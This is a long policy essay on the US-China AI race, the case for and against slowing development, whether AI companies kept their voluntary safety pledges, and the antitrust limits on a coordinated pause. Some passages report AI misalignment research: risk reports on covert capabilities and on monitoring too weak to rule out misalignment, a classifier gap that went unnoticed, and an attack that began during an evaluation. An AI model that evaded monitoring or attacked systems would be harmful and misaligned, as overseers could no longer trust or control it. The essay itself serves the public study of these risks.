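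The gap looks much smaller when it is given as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts it at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, puts it at around 3 percent (China Daily, 2026). These percentages mean little without the rating scale behind them. If the best models score about 1,500 on a rating based on users' preferences, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any of the models.

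A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but its size depends on which models the analyst compares. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 the previous December and 153 in February. The Chinese model is seven months behind if the analyst compares it with the December model and five months behind if the analyst compares it with the February one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

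The gap also varies by task and from month to month. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the best American models at building web interfaces, prompting the Axios story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It was far behind at hacking, though CAISI warns that this score is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one overall ranking (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they may understate the American lead.

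### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. That matches the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment, so in principle the United States could build the lead and then use it to slow down. But a government that uses a month of its lead for caution no longer has that month for deterrence or bargaining. Anthropic hopes for a future in which the lead keeps growing in 2028, American developers release one breakthrough model after another, and no one slows down.

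Slowing the follower is a better way to combine the two aims. If the new rule did double the time between Moonshot's releases, American developers could halve their own pace without losing ground to it. This is the most coherent version of Amodei's position, and it explains how he can support both chip controls and pacing.

However, a national lead does not reduce competition between American companies, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. Even when the gap with China reached 14 months on Epoch's index, the leading American developers did not slow down, though the models of the time were less dangerous. By contrast, developers endorsed pacing in September 2026, when many people thought the lead had almost gone. A lead probably makes caution easier to defend politically, but someone still has to require companies to be cautious.

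The effect on Beijing is the larger risk. In mid-2025, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued that American controls were blocking any worldwide safety regime, because none can work without China. If each government believes that the first to build very powerful AI will dominate the other, the one that thinks it is losing may consider attacking data centres or moving against Taiwan and its chip factories. The essay also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

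Anthropic said openly that it wanted to "lock in" a lead, and a month later it asked for a verified pause. Chinese officials who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the pause is meant to preserve the lead. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has named Claude and GPT as tools that attackers could use to exploit software flaws. That fear might make him want limits on such models, or it might make him want China to have models that are just as strong.

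Yet controls haven't ended cooperation. China agreed to the incident channel in September, after almost four years of chip restrictions. Washington issued the remote-access rule in the week of Trump's planned visit to China and prepared for retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). So Beijing, even under pressure, will accept measures that require little sacrifice. The incident channel is almost no evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its own developers.

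Chip controls give Washington bargaining power with China only if it is willing to relax them. The Cairo Review suggests relaxing them first on chips for running models rather than training them. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, but it doesn't name a concession that China could gain by cooperating. Moolenaar says the best chips are "simply not for sale". If that is the settled American position, China has little to gain from a deal except an end to the race, which it might still hope to win.

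### A coalition of democracies and its critics

In a late 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build a military advantage and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The coalition would gradually isolate its "worst adversaries" until they were better off accepting the same bargain. His June 2026 essay keeps the coalition and treats universal participation as a longer-term goal.

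In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees with Amodei about the danger but not about who should belong to the coalition. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which include China, and countries that had no part in writing the rules are less likely to follow them. Ryan points out that inspections in the nuclear age were designed for rivals as well as friends. He proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards.

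A broad process can take a decade and produce nothing. Ryan gives the example of the talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A coalition could act sooner, and its members already control most of the chip supply chain. They can use that control to limit how much computing power China has, but they still need China's consent to inspect its data centres and check how it uses that power.

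Ryan's objection is strongest against a coalition that never expands. If democracies agreed among themselves first, they could test standards that a wider treaty could later adopt. The Cairo Review's objection applies even to this first agreement, because the measures a coalition takes to stay ahead may make China less willing to join later.

### The case against slowing down at all

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI will soon cure diseases, people who could have been saved will die during the delay.

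About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and a slowdown postponed this by a year, 6 million more people would die. The slowdown would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would lower it further. The deaths caused by delay therefore outweigh the case for a slowdown only if the danger is very small or a slowdown would hardly reduce it, and many opponents believe one or the other.

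Critics also complain that limits protect the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Chatbot subscribers have since sued Anthropic and three rivals over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Restrictions on open-weight models would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition. The House Homeland Security Committee, which is critical of Chinese AI, found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models for their price, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt them. These are good reasons to design limits carefully, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

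Some researchers think the danger from AI is overstated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They write that keeping AI under control "does not require drastic policy interventions". They would rather make society more resilient, and worry that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

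Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that arise as businesses and governments adopt AI. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a developer before anyone else adopts anything. The Hugging Face attack also began inside a developer, during an evaluation. It did little damage, as they might have predicted, but slow adoption did not prevent it.

This view is also hard to reconcile with the argument for keeping a lead, though both are reasons to oppose a slowdown pact. If AI spreads over decades, keeping or losing an eight-month lead matters much less than Anthropic believes. Such a lead could decide the balance of power only if AI is so powerful that its makers' warnings about losing control of it deserve to be taken seriously.

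## Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

Amodei wants companies to go first because they can act without waiting for anyone else. Their voluntary limits can reduce risk while legislatures and diplomats work on binding rules, but only if companies keep their promises when competition makes that expensive. If they don't, a law or treaty has to come first.

A company can break a promise outright, for example by missing a deadline it accepted. It can also rewrite the promise before having to act on it, or make one so vague that no one can tell whether it has kept it. Penalties can deter a company from breaking a promise, but they do little to prevent rewriting unless someone outside the company controls the text. Inspectors can't do much with a promise that has no clear meaning.

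### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous capabilities (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises concerned public trust: marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting what models can and can't do, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

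The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system to check whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, counting only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

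The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but half of the 16 passed automatically because they make no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the individual scores.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

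A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the reports on their models, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitment gives no detail beyond "protecting children", so it is hard to say what would break it.

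The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but most would probably have done that anyway to sell the models. Companies did worse on commitments that brought less commercial benefit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the commitment to help citizens understand the technology.

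OpenAI made a more exact promise the same month, to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligence, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to its share. If that account is right, OpenAI broke the promise within a year, while it was competing hard to release new products.

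### Seoul and the February 2025 deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained safety commitments from 16 companies, including the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI. By February 2025, new signatories had brought the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Two of the newcomers, 01.AI and MiniMax, were also Chinese.

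The signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, decide what level of severe risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would stay below it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models" whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

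The deadline is the easiest part to check. METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and all three Chinese signatories were not among them. The commitments contained no penalty for being late, so the companies that missed the deadline faced only criticism.

xAI published its framework on time, but it was only a draft that applied to future models the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, by about 10 May. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, but did not publish the revised framework until late August. The delay was short, but it clearly broke the company's promise.

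Google's case is less clear. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report on the model about three weeks later. A safety report is much less useful once millions of people have started using the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. It could deny the breach because the commitments require openness about safety but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

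The promise not to build or release an unacceptably dangerous model is the most important of the Seoul commitments and the hardest to test. Each company chooses its own threshold for unacceptable danger, and Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A company that wants to go ahead with a model can set a high threshold, or decide that its safeguards are good enough, without openly breaking the promise.

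### What Chinese developers promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and research the risks of frontier AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that these promises had much in common with those of Western companies.

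But the Chinese companies did not promise to publish thresholds or to stop if they could not control a risk. So Zhipu has made that promise only in Seoul, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not made it in either place.

There is less evidence about whether the Chinese signatories have kept their promises than about whether the American ones have. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, found that few of the leading ones had published safety test results by 2025. This suggests that the promise of openness changed little at first. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for safety. But it graded their overall practice, not their compliance with the alliance's commitments, and it relied heavily on what companies disclose. Chinese developers may test more than they publish, particularly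 because they have to submit test results to the regulator before launching a chatbot.

### Clauses that let a company loosen its rules

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

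A company that makes a conditional commitment to slow down promises to be careful if others are, whereas OpenAI's clause allows it to be less careful if someone else is. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps only a little when the rival has almost no safeguards.

Still, the clause has some advantages over a promise with no exceptions. It sets out in advance what might make OpenAI change course, and it requires OpenAI to disclose when it does. A company that had promised never to change course might do so anyway and keep quiet. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

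The same problem arises with the framework's highest level of danger, "critical". Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may be consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already worked out safeguards for such a model, but the company itself decided that a restricted release was enough and a halt wasn't needed.

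### How Anthropic rewrote its pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

The policy did affect what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic kept its promise to meet the security standard for such models, but eight days before the release it had narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

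The much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. Time magazine, which saw the policy before its release, reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a roadmap of the company's own safety plans and rules for regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

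| Issue | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic must have specified safeguards at each level of capability | Anthropic recommends safeguards to the industry and sets out its own plans in a roadmap |
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic delays if it believes that it is in the lead and that the danger is significant |
| Rivals | From 2024, Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts |
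| Evidence | Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold | Risk Reports that weigh the evidence on overall risk, with provision for outside review |

The old pause depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, while the new delay also depends on its position relative to its rivals. Under this clause, a company in second place would have no duty to delay, however dangerous its models were.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise or only rewrote one. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might relax important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Critics reply that the commitment to pause read as unconditional, and that people relied on it when making important decisions. They argue that if Anthropic had meant it would pause only if others did, it could have written that.

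In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable. But he credits the company for admitting this openly, since "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". He is right that an open change is better, because rivals and governments can respond to it. Still, the original promise lasted only until the company concluded that it could no longer be the only one keeping it.

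The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. That promise had no exception for a company behind its rivals. Anthropic could say that it will keep its risks below a threshold it chooses itself, but this would confirm that the Seoul promise restricts companies very little.

Anthropic has kept changing the policy since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some revision is sensible, because no one knew in 2023 which tests would be useful three years later. But to check whether Anthropic kept a promise, an outsider first has to find out which version was in force at the time.

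The fines in California's SB 53 should make published frameworks more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to put less in the document the law covers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended both this document and the rewritten scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

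Amodei also replied with a list of safety measures that were costly to the company, including very strict filters on biological questions, delaying the release of its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These sacrifices count against the view that Anthropic cares only about winning. But the company made most of these decisions as the occasion arose. They show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, not that it will keep a promise after it has come to think the promise is a mistake.

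### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claims

The new policy depends heavily on the company assessing risk soundly. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was widely thought to be in the lead, so its promise to delay depended mainly on whether it judged the danger significant. In its August report, Anthropic rated the danger "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that judgement on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore relies more on the models being weak or well-behaved than on the company being able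 to stop them.

METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

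This is only mildly reassuring. If the models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to do serious harm, it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The review was also limited because the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an arrangement that predated the embedded evaluators' access. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

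METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR updated its review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so even a fairly precise warning level proved open to change and interpretation.

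Outside review can also miss a failure that the company itself hasn't noticed. According to a blogger's reading of the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The disclosure led the company to raise its earlier estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic seems to have meant to keep its promise and failed by accident. The failure became public, though rather late, because a policy required the company to publish its assessments.

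No promise limited the overall speed of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That may be hard to reconcile with Amodei's calls for pacing, but it did not break the autumn pledges.

### The cryptography request

The latest dispute began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, each testing their own company's unreleased models, discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. Both companies reported the flaws to the US government. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked the companies to pause this research. A small team was to do any further work in close coordination with the agency,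 according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had told the government about similar progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one. The public therefore can't be sure what the government requested or whether the companies complied.

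Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

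Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unilateral pause, and the argument is stronger here. Finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the faulty encryption, and researchers have long tested codes by trying to break them. But the argument doesn't justify every further experiment. Once the companies know a weakness exists, developing a complete attack may help someone who steals it more than it helps defenders.

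Most of what the companies promised is difficult for outsiders to check. They did not say how many people still have access to the findings or who would confirm that their security had improved. In Wang and colleagues' study, companies gave the least evidence of protecting secrets from theft. The NSA may know more. VandeHei compares its private scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such pressure may restrain a company more than a public pledge does, but because it is secret, rivals and the public cannot tell whether it works.

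One commitment in the statement does have a date. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their own systems to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner. Outsiders will be able to check part of this because any visitor's browser can detect which kind of encryption a website uses.

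## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened promises that each had made on its own, and both pointed to rivals that might not match their restraint. Competitors could address that problem by making promises to each other, but this might be illegal. Antitrust law (the American term for competition law) forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete, and AI developers compete largely on how fast they improve their models.

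### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

Companies can make an agreement without writing it down or meeting in secret, but watching each other and behaving alike is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because each might have done so for its own reasons. By contrast, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court inferred an agreement among eight film distributors, although no one had proved that they talked to each other. A cinema chain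 had asked all eight to insist on minimum ticket prices, in a letter that listed every recipient, and they complied.

The 1939 case creates a legal risk for conditional commitments. If one developer announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, and the rivals publicly accept and then slow down, a court could treat this as an agreement. A developer that slows down regardless of its rivals avoids this risk.

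*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge agreements in two main ways. They condemn a few types outright, or "per se", including agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. The companies can't argue in their defense that such an agreement did more good than harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Defendants often win under the rule of reason but rarely under the per se rule, so the court's choice of rule can decide the case.

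Agreements to limit output are in the forbidden group because they raise prices, as price fixing does. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, bread becomes more expensive even if they never mention prices. A coordinated pause looks similar, since developers would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would struggle to make this argument, because they already build models without any such agreement.

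Safety has been a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had chosen competition and that any exception had to come from Congress, even if low bids could lead to bad engineering.

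*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. This is a good reason to change the law, but relying on it in court would be risky. Developers could also argue that a delay makes the product safer for its buyers, which would count as a benefit to competition because it improves quality. But this argument covers only dangers to customers, and the dangers that prompt calls for pacing threaten everyone else too.

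The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the agreement. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If an agreement made 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month worth 5 percent less for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it.

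Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law. If developers signed an unlawful pact and one of them broke it, the others would probably have no legal remedy, so the pact would be no more binding than a public pledge.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing safety research carries little antitrust risk, because customers lose nothing when a company learns how to find a dangerous flaw. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But access to an unreleased model could reveal what a rival is about to launch, and companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this concern may explain why the 2025 tests covered only released models. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping launch dates and prices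 to themselves when they share test methods and incident reports.

A common testing standard is somewhat riskier. The legal risk is lower if any developer can take part, independent experts choose the tests and each company decides for itself how to respond to the results, but it rises if leading companies write a standard that smaller ones can't meet. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to their conduct, even though the association was a private body writing safety rules.

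Agreeing to delay releases carries much more legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and all the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little antitrust concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a court might condemn a contract between the companies as illegal per se. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each company contracted separately with the same outside auditor, who would run objective tests and announce the pauses, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Keeping the pause short, with a fixed end, and limiting it to the dangerous capability would also help.

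The features that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff challenge it in court. Verification, penalties for cheating and notices of failed tests are all evidence of an agreement and its terms.

A joint cap on training carries the most legal risk. It would limit research whether or not any model had failed a test, perhaps for years, and it could preserve the current ranking of the leading companies. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so in future. The carmakers were accused of delaying a protective technology, whereas AI developers would be delaying a dangerous one, but both cases involve rivals agreeing not to compete on innovation. Developers could defend a cap by saying that they would still compete on price, service and new uses for existing models.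 That argument might help under the rule of reason, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in northern California. Suing on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

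The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said three days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes that work as steps to address safety issues, which is not the same as an agreement to slow down.

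The plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence against him. In his essay, he suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission in future.

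The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is partly because that objection would fail, since courts have long protected competitors' right to lobby the government together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. So he objects to the companies making safety decisions among themselves, and he isn't arguing for less caution.

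The subscribers' claim that the companies made an agreement looks weak. Amodei tied coordination to government help, and neither he nor the rivals who endorsed his essay named a speed, a date or a model to delay. OpenAI's later pause and Anthropic's later delay each had its own explanation. The subscribers would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged pact, which is difficult because it was six days old when they sued. Private messages between the companies might help the subscribers, but they will probably get these only if the case survives an early motion to dismiss. As of 20 September, the case had not gone beyond the complaint.

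OpenAI's November proposal that all developers accept shared limits on capability could be more useful to a future plaintiff, because it invites rivals to limit the product itself. Companies that accepted the proposal and complied would look much more like the film distributors in 1939.

### Who could make a slowdown lawful?

| Route | Who can grant it | What it could cover | Protection from private suits |
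|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Research, testing and perhaps some kinds of pause | None |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | One specific plan | None |
| Joint-research statute | Congress has already passed it; companies file a notice | Research and testing, but not limits on output | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages |
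| Voluntary agreement for national defence | The president, with the attorney general's approval | Cooperation the government sponsors | A defence for companies that follow the agreement |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress specifies | Full, if Congress also overrides state antitrust law |
| Direct legal mandate | Congress | Limits the government sets | Full, for companies that only do what the law requires |

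A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would give companies only partial protection, because subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Informal approval would protect them even less. When oil companies argued in 1940 that officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, the Supreme Court replied that only the procedure Congress had set out could have given them immunity. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September "morally" binding. Under the 1940 ruling, that accord would not protect an agreement on the pace of AI development.

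Guidance could still make companies less afraid to cooperate. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are now updating them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked them to give companies more certainty about safety testing and standards. The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. The United States has about five frontier developers, so a project involving three of them would leave only two outside and would not have qualified unless the agencies also counted foreign developers.

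A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This can take months, though in 2020 the agencies promised answers within a week for joint work on COVID-19. Such a letter would suit a testing standard or a shared auditor, but companies would find it much harder to get a favorable one for a cap on training.

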